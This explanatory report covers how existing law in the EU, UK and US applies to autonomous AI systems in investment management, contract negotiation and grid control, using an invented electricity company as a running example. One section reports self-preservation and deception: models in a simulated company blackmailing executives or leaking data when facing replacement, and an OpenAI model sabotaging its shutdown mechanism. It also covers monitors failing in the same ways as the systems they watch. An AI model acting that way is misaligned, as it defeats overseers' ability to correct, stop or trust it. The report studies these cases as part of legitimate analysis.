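# Autonomous AI in investment, contract negotiation and critical infrastructure: where existing law fits, where it fails, and how to keep someone accountable

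## What it means to put an AI system in charge, and what existing law assumes

An autonomous AI system is a computer system that acts on the world outside it without a person reviewing each action. It might buy and sell securities for a pension fund, agree a price with a supplier, or open and close valves in a water network. When a business installs one, the system makes decisions that a trader, a buyer or a control-room engineer used to make. Legislators and judges designed the rules for such decisions for people, and for companies that act through people. How well those rules work when software decides depends on both the software and what the rules assume.

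### Automation, autonomy and AI agents

Automation is an older and wider idea than autonomy. A thermostat, or a standing order at a bank, follows a procedure that a person set in advance, and the same input produces the same result every time. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, defines autonomy as the ability to complete objectives with limited or no human input, control or oversight. Most modern AI systems also learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. This lets them handle tasks that nobody could reduce to rules, but it also makes them harder to predict.

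An AI agent is an autonomous AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal using software tools. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares earlier language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and AI agents to autopilots. An agent told by a manager to renew a maintenance contract might look up the current terms, ask suppliers for quotes, compare them and send an acceptance. It records what it has done and adjusts the plan when a step fails. This use of "agent" comes from computer science and has no legal meaning. In law, an agent is a person or company that has authority to act for another, the principal, and owes them duties.

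The developer builds the AI system, and the deployer uses it in its own business. But the Law Commission lists seven stages in the supply chain, from collecting training data to monitoring the finished system, and a different company in a different country may handle each one. A power company that deploys an AI system may never have dealt with the firm that trained the model inside it.

### Five levels of autonomy

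AI systems vary greatly in how much they do alone. *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), sets out a five-level scale for this. The DRCF brings together the UK's regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications, and it published the paper to prompt discussion, not as policy.

The lowest level of autonomy is the "tool", which does only what a user asks in the moment, such as summarising a document. An "assistant" can plan a few steps and use approved software, but it only proposes each next step for the user to carry out. An "operator" completes a bounded task once someone has authorised it, handles routine exceptions and reports back. A "collaborator" starts and coordinates work without constant prompting and needs human approval only for high-impact decisions. An "autonomous actor" makes decisions, manages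 resources and improves itself with little human help, perhaps within a budget limit and with a kill switch, a control that stops it immediately.

The DRCF judged that, as of March 2026, most practical deployments were assistants or operators and the two highest levels were still largely theoretical. Agents have become more capable since then. The invented examples below illustrate the assistant and operator levels in investment, contracts and infrastructure.

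| Field | Assistant | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Suggests which holdings to sell so that a fund returns to its target mix; the manager places the orders | Places the orders itself overnight, within limits the manager set, and reports in the morning |
| Contracts | Drafts a counter-offer for a buyer to check and send | Trades offers with a supplier and accepts any deal under a ceiling price |
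| Infrastructure | Recommends pump settings to a control-room engineer | Adjusts the pumps all day to hold water pressure within a set band, and calls an engineer if it cannot |

The legally important step is from assistant to operator. An assistant's user still performs each act and can answer for it in the ordinary way. An operator acts first and reports afterwards, so it is the lowest level that counts as an autonomous AI system in the sense used here. Anyone approving a deployment should keep in mind that the scale measures freedom of action but not the stakes. The DRCF's example of an operator is a system that submits expense claims, but a system that runs a city's pumps could sit at the same level.

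### Software is not a legal person

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties in its own name, such as a human being, a company or a public authority. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue, prosecute, fine or license it. It also owns nothing, so a court cannot make it pay. Proposals to give AI systems some form of legal personality have not become law. When something goes wrong, the injured party or the regulator therefore has to find a person or company to hold responsible.

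Sometimes an AI system may cause harm for which no person or company is liable. The Law Commission calls these cases "liability gaps". The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, is less concerned. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from a system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

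The Law Commission and the Taskforce disagree less than they appear to. The Law Commission accepts that a gap in liability is not always a defect, since plenty of harm that people cause leads to no liability either. The Taskforce makes an exception for unforeseeable acts, which applies where autonomous systems are hardest to predict. The Taskforce also considered only private law, meaning claims between people and businesses, so its confident conclusions do not cover criminal offences, licences or regulators' rules. These matter just as much to someone deploying AI in a fund or a power network.

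### Five things that existing rules tend to assume

The Taskforce's draft attributed the difficulty to English private law having "never previously needed to address the capability of autonomy" in anything but humans. *AI and liability*, a note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, highlights this passage. Many rules outside private law have never needed to address it either. Five assumptions recur in these rules. They are compiled here as a working test of how well an existing rule fits an AI system, and no statute or regulator lists them. A rule may pass only part of the test.

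1. **An identifiable decision-maker.** In England and Wales a company is generally guilty of an offence only if the prosecutor can attribute to it the actions and state of mind of a particular human being.
2. **A state of mind.** Under section 89 of the UK's Financial Services Act 2012, a false statement that may draw someone into certain financial agreements is a crime only if its maker acted knowingly or recklessly.
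3. **Reasons that someone can examine.** A UK public authority with a duty to give reasons must give enough for the person affected to understand the decision and judge whether to challenge it.
4. **Action slow enough to supervise.** Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of certain AI systems, and a person can provide it only with enough time to notice a problem and step in.
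5. **A party able to pay.** The UK's product liability regime lets people whom a defective product injures claim against its producer, partly because producers are well placed to insure against the harm.

Naming a responsible manager and requiring insurance would do much to provide a decision-maker and a payer. Problems with intent, reasons and speed are harder to solve through formal requirements.

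The Law Commission illustrates the section 89 offence with an imaginary company that lets an AI system handle all its letters to investors. The system learns that investors sign more agreements when the letters contain false claims about the company's products, so it includes them. No employee reads the letters before they go out. The prosecutor cannot charge the system, and the company did not know about any particular statement. The prosecutor would therefore have to prove recklessness, which means showing that the company was aware of a risk that the system would send false statements and took that risk unreasonably. The Law Commission thinks this could be difficult if the way the system was built and trained gave the company good reason to think the risk was remote.

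That may be generous to the company. The Law Commission treats it as well known that AI systems produce credible falsehoods, and directors who let one write to investors without reading what it sent would struggle to argue that they had never thought of the risk. But knowing that a system makes mistakes is different from knowing that it has learned to make false claims because they sell, and a prosecutor might prove that the directors were aware of the first risk but not the second.

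Secrecy is one of two obstacles to learning the reasons for an AI system's decision. In *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge sentenced an offender partly on the basis of a risk score from a program whose method was a trade secret, and the state's supreme court let the sentence stand. Disclosure would have helped there. It helps less with the second obstacle, which is that modern AI systems are enormous mathematical functions, and even their developers often cannot explain a given output. The system's own explanation is another output and may not match what produced the decision. Kolt points out that AI agents can keep far more detailed records of their activity than people do. Such records are valuable, but even a complete one may not show why the system acted as it did.

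AI agents can also act too quickly for people to supervise them. The DRCF notes that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, so the transaction is complete before a person can review it. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when about $1 trillion of market value disappeared in 15 minutes. Automated trading, by programs much simpler than today's AI agents, probably made the fall worse.

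Hadfield and Koh observe that firms must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, and that no such system of identity exists for AI agents. The agents also have no assets that a court could seize, so payment has to come from a business behind the system or from its insurer. A thinly funded business may be unable to pay much, and the Law Commission adds that doubt about who is liable can itself make suitable insurance hard to get.

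### Why the usual remedies may work poorly on AI agents

Lawyers and economists have developed remedies for the age-old risk that a representative will be disloyal or careless. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, asks whether those remedies would work on AI agents. In the article, Kolt uses the law of agency to think about the problem and leaves aside whether an AI agent can legally be an agent.

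Whether a representative is human or artificial, the principal knows less than the representative does, and no instruction covers everything. Kolt takes the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which website the agent may use, what it may sell, or to whom. With a human representative, the law fills such gaps with a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care in another person's interest. Incentives, monitoring and enforcement make that duty effective.

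Incentives, such as a share of the profits or the threat of a penalty, tie the representative's interests to the principal's. An AI agent has no money of its own to protect and pursues whatever objective its training gave it. A developer could perhaps build in a concern for the agent's own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong fault. They are suited to problems of motive, such as a chief executive enriching himself at the shareholders' expense, but not to problems of competence, such as a customer-service agent giving wrong answers about an unfamiliar case.

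Recent evidence about AI systems' motives is less reassuring than that contrast suggests. The Law Commission describes a test in which an AI developer placed 16 advanced models in a simulated company and told them that the company would replace them, or that its objectives had changed. Some models blackmailed fictional executives or leaked sensitive information to fictional competitors, even when expressly ordered not to. The scenarios were artificial, so the results are weak evidence of how often models would behave this way in ordinary use. But the behaviour looks more like disloyalty than incompetence, and Kolt accepts that evidence of AI agents pursuing something like self-interest is limited but growing.

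Monitoring is imperfect even when people do the work. A client often cannot tell whether an investment adviser is making a sound decision. AI agents are harder to monitor because they act faster, operate at larger scale and tend to do things nobody expected. Kolt, drawing on the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, also describes a circularity in which a business buys the system because it performs better than people, then relies on people to catch its errors. Other AI systems could monitor at the necessary speed, but they may fail in the same ways as the systems they watch, and a failure will do more damage if their presence has made everyone less careful. Someone must also act on the problems that monitoring finds.

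In ordinary agency, enforcement means dismissal, legal penalties or a ruined reputation. Dismissing an AI agent means switching it off, which may be very disruptive if it is balancing an electricity grid. Some agents might also resist. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged the mechanism meant to shut it down. Fines, prison and disgrace would not obviously deter software. Developers could train an agent to value its freedom so that the threat of losing it would be a deterrent, but this would also give the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

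Kolt argues that these remedies might fail when aimed at the AI agent itself. Companies cannot go to prison either, but they respond to fines and bad publicity because the people who run them do. The same pressure can reach developers and deployers, and Kolt recommends liability for those who build, operate and use AI agents. Whether that pressure changes what the system does depends on how much control the business has over it. A deployer can usually stop using a system but may have had almost no say in its design. Hadfield and Koh also doubt that users will be able to set reliable limits on agents that work from increasingly general instructions.

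## Working out which rules and licences apply

The EU, the UK and the US do not issue a general licence to use AI. A business can find most of its obligations by checking which rules and licences would apply to a person or company doing the same work, and then whether any law adds duties because software does it. The answers depend on what the system does, whom it does it for, how much power it has to act, and which jurisdiction it operates in.

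Ardwell Power is an invented company that runs local electricity networks in the EU, the UK and the US. Unusually for an electricity company, it also manages pension savings for its customers. Ardwell has three autonomous AI systems. The pension system buys and sells investments for the customers' accounts. The contract system agrees prices and terms with suppliers of cables, transformers and maintenance. The grid system adjusts the flow of power around the network to keep costs down.

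### Asking the four questions

Ardwell should describe each system's work in the terms a regulator would use, because a phrase like "AI-powered optimisation" could cover almost anything. Davies, in *Agentic AI, financial advice and the regulatory boundary*, points out that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the UK, regulates activities, not technologies. A small change in what a system does can therefore change which rules apply. The contract system needs no licence to buy transformers, but if Ardwell let it buy wholesale electricity as well, EU and British rules against insider dealing and market manipulation in energy would apply.

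Whether anyone needs a licence often depends on whom the system acts for. A company can generally invest its own spare cash without authorisation as an investment manager. Ardwell's pension system invests customers' money, and all three jurisdictions regulate that activity.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief about liability, is useful for measuring a system's power to act. It considers how broad the system's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside tools it can reach. Ardwell can find most of this in the system's logins, spending limits and connections to equipment. But a rule can still apply after the power to act is removed. In the UK, for example, a personal recommendation to buy an investment can be a regulated activity even if the customer places the order.

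Jurisdiction depends more on where the customers, markets and equipment are than on where the developer has its offices. The EU's AI Act can apply to a company based elsewhere if people use its system's output in the EU.

The table shows where Ardwell would start with each system. Any licence belongs to the company.

| System | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension | Not on the AI Act's high-risk list; managing customers' investments needs authorisation from a national financial regulator | Managing customers' investments needs FCA authorisation | Usually needs registration as an investment adviser, with the Securities and Exchange Commission or a state |
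| Contract | Not on the high-risk list; no licence, but ordinary contract law applies | No licence, but ordinary contract law applies | No licence, but contract law and computer-access law apply |
| Grid | High-risk if it is a "safety component"; electricity licensing and network rules also apply | No AI-specific class; the company needs a network licence from Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain | No federal AI-specific class; federal reliability standards cover the high-voltage grid, and states regulate most local networks |

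The US column contains little about AI because, as the law firm Baker McKenzie observes, few US laws or court decisions explicitly mention AI agents. The firm expects mainly older laws to apply to them. Laws on conduct apply to an agent that can enter computer systems and commit its user to a deal, but mostly not to a chatbot that only produces text.

Computer-fraud law may limit where Ardwell's contract system can log in. Baker McKenzie describes a lawsuit in which an online marketplace accused the developer of an AI browser agent of entering password-protected pages through customers' accounts and disguising the agent's activity as human browsing. A federal district court temporarily barred the agent because it thought the marketplace would probably succeed under federal and Californian computer-fraud laws. The court did not accept that an agent automatically inherits its user's permission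 to enter a site. The order is on hold during an appeal, so the law is unsettled. Ardwell should still check that its suppliers allow AI agents on their ordering portals before the contract system logs in, even though its human buyers already use those portals.

### The EU's high-risk list

Of these regimes, only the AI Act classifies AI systems in detail. Apart from its bans, its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems and include human supervision, record-keeping and incident reporting. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment under certain EU product laws. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

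Annex III lists some financial uses, such as scoring people's creditworthiness, but not managing investments or negotiating business contracts. The pension system could lose a great deal of money without being classed as high-risk, because the classification exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The contract system is outside the list while it deals only with suppliers, but it could fall under the employment entry if Ardwell used it to set the terms of its employees' contracts.

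The infrastructure entry covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on interpreting the list. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that, under the draft, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if a government has also designated the company using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at Ardwell but not at a smaller neighbouring network. The company does not have to tell the developer it has been designated, but it can require compliance with the high-risk rules in its purchasing documents.

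Ardwell should be careful about relying on that condition. The entry in Annex III does not mention designation, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When a cost-saving system becomes a safety component

The grid system is meant to save money. Ardwell's hardest classification question is whether it is also a safety component, and the legal texts support different answers.

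Recital 55 of the AI Act's explanatory preamble describes infrastructure safety components as systems that directly protect people, property or the infrastructure itself, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*). A fire alarm fits this description well, but software that runs the network does not, even though its failure might do far more harm.

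In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 6 now excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation, efficiency and automation. But the next paragraph brings back any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, so a developer calling its product an optimiser does not settle whether it is excluded.

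Suppose Ardwell's grid system shifts power between lines to reduce losses, while separate protective equipment limits the current and disconnects any line that overheats. If the AI fails, Ardwell pays more for electricity, so the system is probably not a safety component. If Ardwell instead relies on the same software to prevent overloads, and a bad decision could start a fire or cut power to a hospital, the system is probably a safety component. The code may be identical in both cases, so Ardwell's engineers need to look at the equipment around it.

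The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page of draft examples follows this approach in places. Software that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk if other equipment handles the core safety functions. The page classes a system that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that analyses traffic flow without triggering any changes.

Other examples are difficult to reconcile. The Commission treats a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown. It treats another anomaly detector as not high-risk because a human operator checks the findings. But as the law firm Arthur Cox points out, human involvement does not affect classification under the guidelines, because it does not change what the system is for. The better explanation for treating a system as not high-risk is probably that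 other safeguards would still work if it failed, whether or not someone checks its output.

The Commission also leaves out a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. It accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability, but reasons that the link to any harm is indirect. This is hard to reconcile with the amended Article 6, which does not require a direct link. The Commission drafted its guidelines two months before the amendment became law, so Ardwell should check for a revised version before relying on this example.

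Ardwell's grid system controls the flow of power itself, unlike any of the electricity examples outside the high-risk class. It is therefore prudent to treat the system as high-risk unless engineers can show that independent equipment would keep people safe whatever the AI did.

### When the high-risk duties apply

The duties for uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The original dates, which many older guides still give, were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The legislators postponed both because neither the technical standards that developers need nor the national bodies that check compliance were ready.

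Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to the type and model of system, not to each copy, so a developer that lawfully sells one copy of a grid controller in November 2027 can still sell the same design in 2029 under the old rules. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system was previously exempt.

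Ardwell could therefore install its grid system before December 2027 and avoid the high-risk duties for years. But it would have to leave the design largely unchanged, which may be difficult because AI developers often replace the model inside a product. The exemption also gives companies a reason to delay improving old systems, which is undesirable in a power network.

### The UK's regulatory perimeter

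For the pension system, the main question in the UK is whether Ardwell is inside the regulatory perimeter, the boundary Parliament sets between activities that need a regulator's authorisation and those that do not. A business that carries on a regulated activity without authorisation or an exemption commits a crime, and its customers may be able to cancel their agreements and recover their money. Managing other people's investments is a regulated activity whether a person or a program picks them, so Ardwell clearly needs authorisation. It is less clear whether a company that supplies an AI agent directly to the public does.

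The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (24 November 2026) covers such companies. The FCA addressed it to regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms, and is already talking to businesses that want to offer personal AI agents to UK consumers. It is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. The company behind such an agent must work out which of these activities need authorisation.

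A company that needs authorisation still needs it if it calls itself a technology provider. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, financial promotions, some information services, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may require authorisation. The FCA says it can intervene when a company offers regulated services without authorisation, and will do so if necessary. It also expects AI providers to be clear about the limits of the financial information and advice their models produce, and to back up their disclaimers with practical safeguards.

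The FCA warned that some agents will need authorisation at launch and others only later, as they change. For example, an app that explains pension charges might suggest a cheaper fund after one update and move the customer's savings there after another. Either update could bring the business within the regulatory perimeter, even if the developer sees it as an ordinary new feature. The FCA intends to keep assessing agentic services as they change, so a business cannot rely for long on a legal opinion from launch.

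Firms that are already authorised remain responsible for an AI system even if they bought it from someone else, and their senior managers are accountable for it too. The FCA expects firms to understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls would work in real time and under stress. They must also consider whether their own platforms and those of their commercial partners can withstand disruption. The Consumer Duty still applies, so firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers.

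The FCA also asked firms to prepare for customers who use their own AI agents. Ardwell's pension business might receive a transfer request from software that claims to represent a customer. Ardwell needs a way to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It also needs to give the customer a way to get help if something goes wrong. It must then decide whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and work out what liability it would take on by accepting them.

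The FCA left that decision to firms. Accepting every instruction would invite fraud, but refusing them all could become unpopular. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) cites research for the FCA suggesting that around a fifth of UK adults may be likely to use AI that acts autonomously within goals they have set.

That research accompanied the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA published in July 2026. According to Freshfields (2026), the review found that the existing framework was a strong foundation but expected autonomous systems to put increasing pressure on the perimeter. The FCA has since promised a "policy sprint" on AI agents for firms, policymakers and technology providers, though Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, notes that it has set no date. The FCA's AI Lab already helps firms develop and test such products.

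### An assistant whose job changes with each request

Classification works best when a system has one purpose. Suppose Ardwell also gives its customers and staff a general-purpose assistant, built on a large language model, that can use the company's software.

A customer asks the assistant how pension charges work, and it gives information. The customer then asks whether to move into bonds. The assistant knows the customer's age, salary and savings from earlier conversations and recommends the move, which may be regulated advice. When the customer tells it to go ahead, it carries out a transaction. The conversation takes two minutes, and nobody at Ardwell has changed the product. The FCA acknowledged that personalised context makes these regulatory questions harder. An assistant that remembers a customer's circumstances may tailor its reply even to a general question, and tailoring is much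 of what separates advice from information.

The UK has not settled whether the companies behind general-purpose AI models should themselves come under financial regulation. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* reports that Mills called on the government to examine whether the FCA's rules should cover the use of models like ChatGPT or Claude.

Classification under the AI Act depends on a system's "intended purpose", but a general assistant has no single purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user defines the purpose by deciding what to do with the assistant. The Commission disagrees in its draft. It would treat a system as high-risk if the developer presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if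 the marketing promotes it.

The Act's wording better supports the Commission's position, because it defines intended purpose as the use that the "provider", roughly the developer, intends. But the Commission's approach could make an assistant high-risk even for customers who only use it to write emails. Developers can avoid this by excluding high-risk uses clearly and everywhere.

That moves the risk to businesses like Ardwell. Suppose the developer has excluded infrastructure control, and an Ardwell engineer connects the assistant to the grid anyway. Ardwell has changed the intended purpose, and if the new use is high-risk, Ardwell takes on the provider's legal duties. The original developer would normally have to supply technical documentation and disclose known limitations, but Article 25 exempts it if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Ardwell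 would then have to prove the safety of a system it did not build and may not be able to inspect.

The most workable approach is to classify an assistant by the most heavily regulated thing it can do, and to remove any ability that Ardwell does not want to be responsible for. An assistant with no connection to the grid controls cannot operate them, whatever an engineer types. Removing abilities works less well for financial advice, because an assistant can give it just by generating text. Ardwell would have to restrict what the assistant discusses, test it with the kind of personal questions customers ask, and seek authorisation if it still gives advice. Ardwell should repeat this assessment whenever the assistant gains a new tool, model, source of personal data or group of users.

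## Letting an AI system manage other people's money

Once Ardwell has its licences, it must be able to show that it manages its customers' pension savings loyally and with care. Using software to choose the investments does not lower this standard. A 2017 EU regulation, whose wording the UK kept after Brexit, makes a firm that manages portfolios through an automated system as responsible for their suitability as a firm that employs people to do it.

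US courts treat investment advisers as fiduciaries under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which means they owe clients a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* restates both duties for advisers who vote on clients' shares, and they also apply to choosing investments. The duty of care requires an adviser to have a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives and to act in the client's best interest. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to disclose every material fact about the relationship, including conflicts of interest, and to get the client's informed consent to them.

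Brokers follow separate rules, including Regulation Best Interest, which requires them to act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation. They also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own regulator, whose Rule 3110 requires them to have a reasonably designed system of supervision. Ardwell's US pension business is an adviser, but the broker that carries out its trades must follow FINRA's rules.

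### Showing that an investment suits the client

Some evidence of suitability doesn't depend on understanding the model. Ardwell needs a record of each customer's age, savings, goals and ability to bear losses, a target portfolio based on that record, and regular checks that the account matches the target. Anyone can see that a 63-year-old who plans to retire next year shouldn't have everything in technology shares. But the system must use the customer's details. The law firm Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) warns that using a prompt not tailored to the client would probably breach an adviser's duty of care.

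Showing a reasonable basis for each investment is harder. Debevoise thinks an AI tool should identify which information led to a choice and how much each piece mattered, in a form that a professional can check in time. A broker must also be able to show that it considered costs and reasonably available alternatives. Many models cannot identify the information behind a choice, and the explanations they generate are unreliable.

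Ardwell can partly check the system's explanations by changing one input at a time. If the system still buys a company's shares after a tester doubles the company's debts in the data, the level of debt probably did not drive the choice, even if the system's explanation cited it. These tests show what matters only in the cases tested, and the system may behave differently in a market crash.

Past performance is weaker evidence than it looks. Debevoise describes a Reddit user who let ChatGPT run a live portfolio of very small companies. The portfolio was nearly 30% ahead of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at first, but about 24% behind by week 12 and later about 35% behind. A firm that approved the system after the first few weeks could have shown a regulator excellent figures that did not predict the later underperformance.

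All of this evidence applies only to one version of the system. If a supplier replaces the underlying model in March, tests from January may no longer show how the system behaves. Ardwell should repeat the tests before accepting the update and, if the supplier allows it, keep the old version so that it can reproduce earlier decisions. A system that keeps learning from live markets has no stable version to test, so Ardwell would need to save copies at intervals and limit how much the system could change between them.

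### Conflicts of interest that nobody intended

An adviser who steers clients into expensive funds usually knows it. A model might do the same because its developer trained it to increase revenue, or because it learned from the records of advisers who favoured those funds. If Ardwell has not found this conflict of interest, it cannot disclose it to customers or get their consent.

The best evidence of loyalty is therefore a record of what the developer trained the system to maximise, together with tests for bias. Ardwell could offer the system pairs of funds that differ only in how much they pay Ardwell. If the system keeps choosing the fund that pays more, Ardwell has a conflict to remove or disclose.

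Firms must also be honest about how much the software does. Debevoise cites the SEC's case against the hedge fund manager BlueCrest Capital. BlueCrest mentioned "quantitative strategies" but did not tell investors that an algorithm was managing a significant part of their money and doing worse than the firm's human traders. It had also moved many of its best traders to a private fund for its own partners and staff, so its use of the algorithm also involved a conflict of interest.

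In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule to stop firms using predictive technology to influence investors' behaviour for the firm's benefit and to the investors' detriment (Vedder Price, *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules*, 2025). Brokers and advisers would have had to evaluate conflicts of interest in their use of this technology, then eliminate or neutralise the effect of any that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's (Swan and Appelman, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*, 2025). Disclosing a conflict would not have been enough. The SEC reasoned that software can spread a conflict to many investors quickly, and may be too complex for a disclosure to mean much to them.

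Opponents objected to both the rule's breadth and its remedy. Its definition of covered technology included any "algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method" (*SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*), and critics pointed out that this could include an ordinary spreadsheet. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade body, argued that the burdens were broad and prescriptive and could discourage innovation (401(k) Specialist, *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*). Others asked why a firm should have to remove a conflict of interest in software when it could disclose the same conflict in a human adviser.

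The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) confirms that any future rule would need a new proposal. The critics had a good case that the proposal was too broad. But disclosure and consent only work for conflicts the firm knows about, and the withdrawal left firms with no specific duty to look for conflicts a model has learned. A narrower rule requiring firms to test systems that recommend or choose investments would have addressed much of the critics' objection.

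### Supervision, and the people who answer for it

FINRA told brokers in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A broker's evidence of compliance with Rule 3110, the supervision rule, would include written procedures, a list of approved tools, test results, and records of who reviewed what. The law firm Debevoise also suggests watching for patterns across accounts. If many unrelated customers suddenly start buying shares in small technology companies, the broker should find out whether an AI tool is behind it and whether the shares suit all of those customers.

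In January 2026, FINRA published its observations on AI agents after talking to numerous member firms about how they use them. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by Greg Ruppert, a FINRA executive vice president, describes six types of agent that firms are beginning to explore. Five hold conversations, write software, detect fraud, look for suspicious trading or automate office processes. The sixth analyses markets, devises trading strategies and carries out the trades, with varying amounts of human oversight.

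Ruppert's list of risks includes agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority, or pursue badly designed rewards in ways that hurt investors. Multi-step reasoning can also be hard to trace, and a general-purpose agent may not know enough about the industry. The document creates no new requirements. Its most useful point for a supervisor is that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. An experienced trader would query an order 100 times the usual size without being told to. A firm using an AI agent has to anticipate such situations and write down the limits.

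People also change the software. The hedge fund manager Two Sigma settled SEC charges for $90 million in January 2025 after a researcher altered live trading models without adequate oversight, according to the CFA Institute's opinion blog post *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026). A firm that could show who had requested, tested and approved each change would have been in a much stronger position.

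The UK goes further in making named people responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, anyone who takes certain senior roles at a financial firm needs the FCA's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. Section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in an area they managed and they did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. The FCA has to prove both, so a senior manager is not automatically liable for everything the AI system does.

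Suppose Ardwell's pension system moves cautious savers into risky funds. The head of investments would want to show what tests they saw before approving the system, what limits they set, what reports they received, and what they did when a report looked wrong. They would not need to explain every calculation inside the model, just as they would not need to know an employee's every thought. But they would struggle to defend approving a system that nobody at Ardwell understood well enough to test or knew how to stop.

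Ardwell should also decide in advance who is responsible. Otherwise, the head of investments may think the technology director is checking the model, while the technology director thinks checking it is an investment matter. The statements of responsibilities should name one person who answers for the whole pension system, including the parts Ardwell bought from suppliers.

### Research, decisions and trades

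The evidence a firm needs depends on how far the AI goes.

| What the AI does | What a person does | What the firm should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Researches an investment | Forms a view and decides | The person checked the research and had their own reasons |
| Chooses an investment | Approves or rejects the choice | The person had enough time and information to say no, and sometimes did |
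| Chooses and trades | Approves the system and watches the results | The tests, limits and monitoring justified letting it act alone |

The middle row is easy to fake. If an employee approves 400 trades an hour, the approvals on file are no real evidence that the employee used judgement.

AlphaGPT, a system at the hedge fund manager Man Group, does research but cannot put its trading signals into live use. According to AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*, an interview with the senior portfolio manager Ziang Fang, it proposes signals, writes the code for them and tests them on historical data before any person sees the output. The signals then go through the same review as human research, developers inspect the code line by line, and only the investment committee can send a signal into live trading. The CFA Institute piece nevertheless opens with a portfolio rebalancing itself at 3:07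 a.m. while no manager is awake, and gives AlphaGPT as an example of how close this is.

Fang also told AI Street that people "review every step". That fits the rest of the account if they check each step after AlphaGPT has finished, though Fang does not say this explicitly in the interview. WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI* reports that Gary Collier, Man Group's chief technology officer, has also said that human committees vet ideas that come from AI. So AlphaGPT can do a great deal of work on its own but cannot put clients' money at risk without a person's involvement.

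The committee still has a difficult job because AlphaGPT can produce ideas in minutes, and the more ideas it tests, the more will look profitable by luck. If it tried 1,000 worthless signals and the test wrongly passed one in 20, about 50 would look good. The committee therefore needs to know how many ideas failed as well as how well the ones that passed did. Fang named both this problem and lookahead bias. Text from 2024 includes reports of which companies did well in 2023, so if a language model was trained on that text, a test on 2023 data will overstate how well the model performs.

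Man Group requires AlphaGPT to produce a hypothesis with an economic rationale before testing and does not let it reverse the hypothesis afterwards. AlphaGPT also logs a reason for each decision, which Fang considers "full transparency". But the hypothesis, the code and the test results are better evidence, because a person can check them without trusting the logged reasons.

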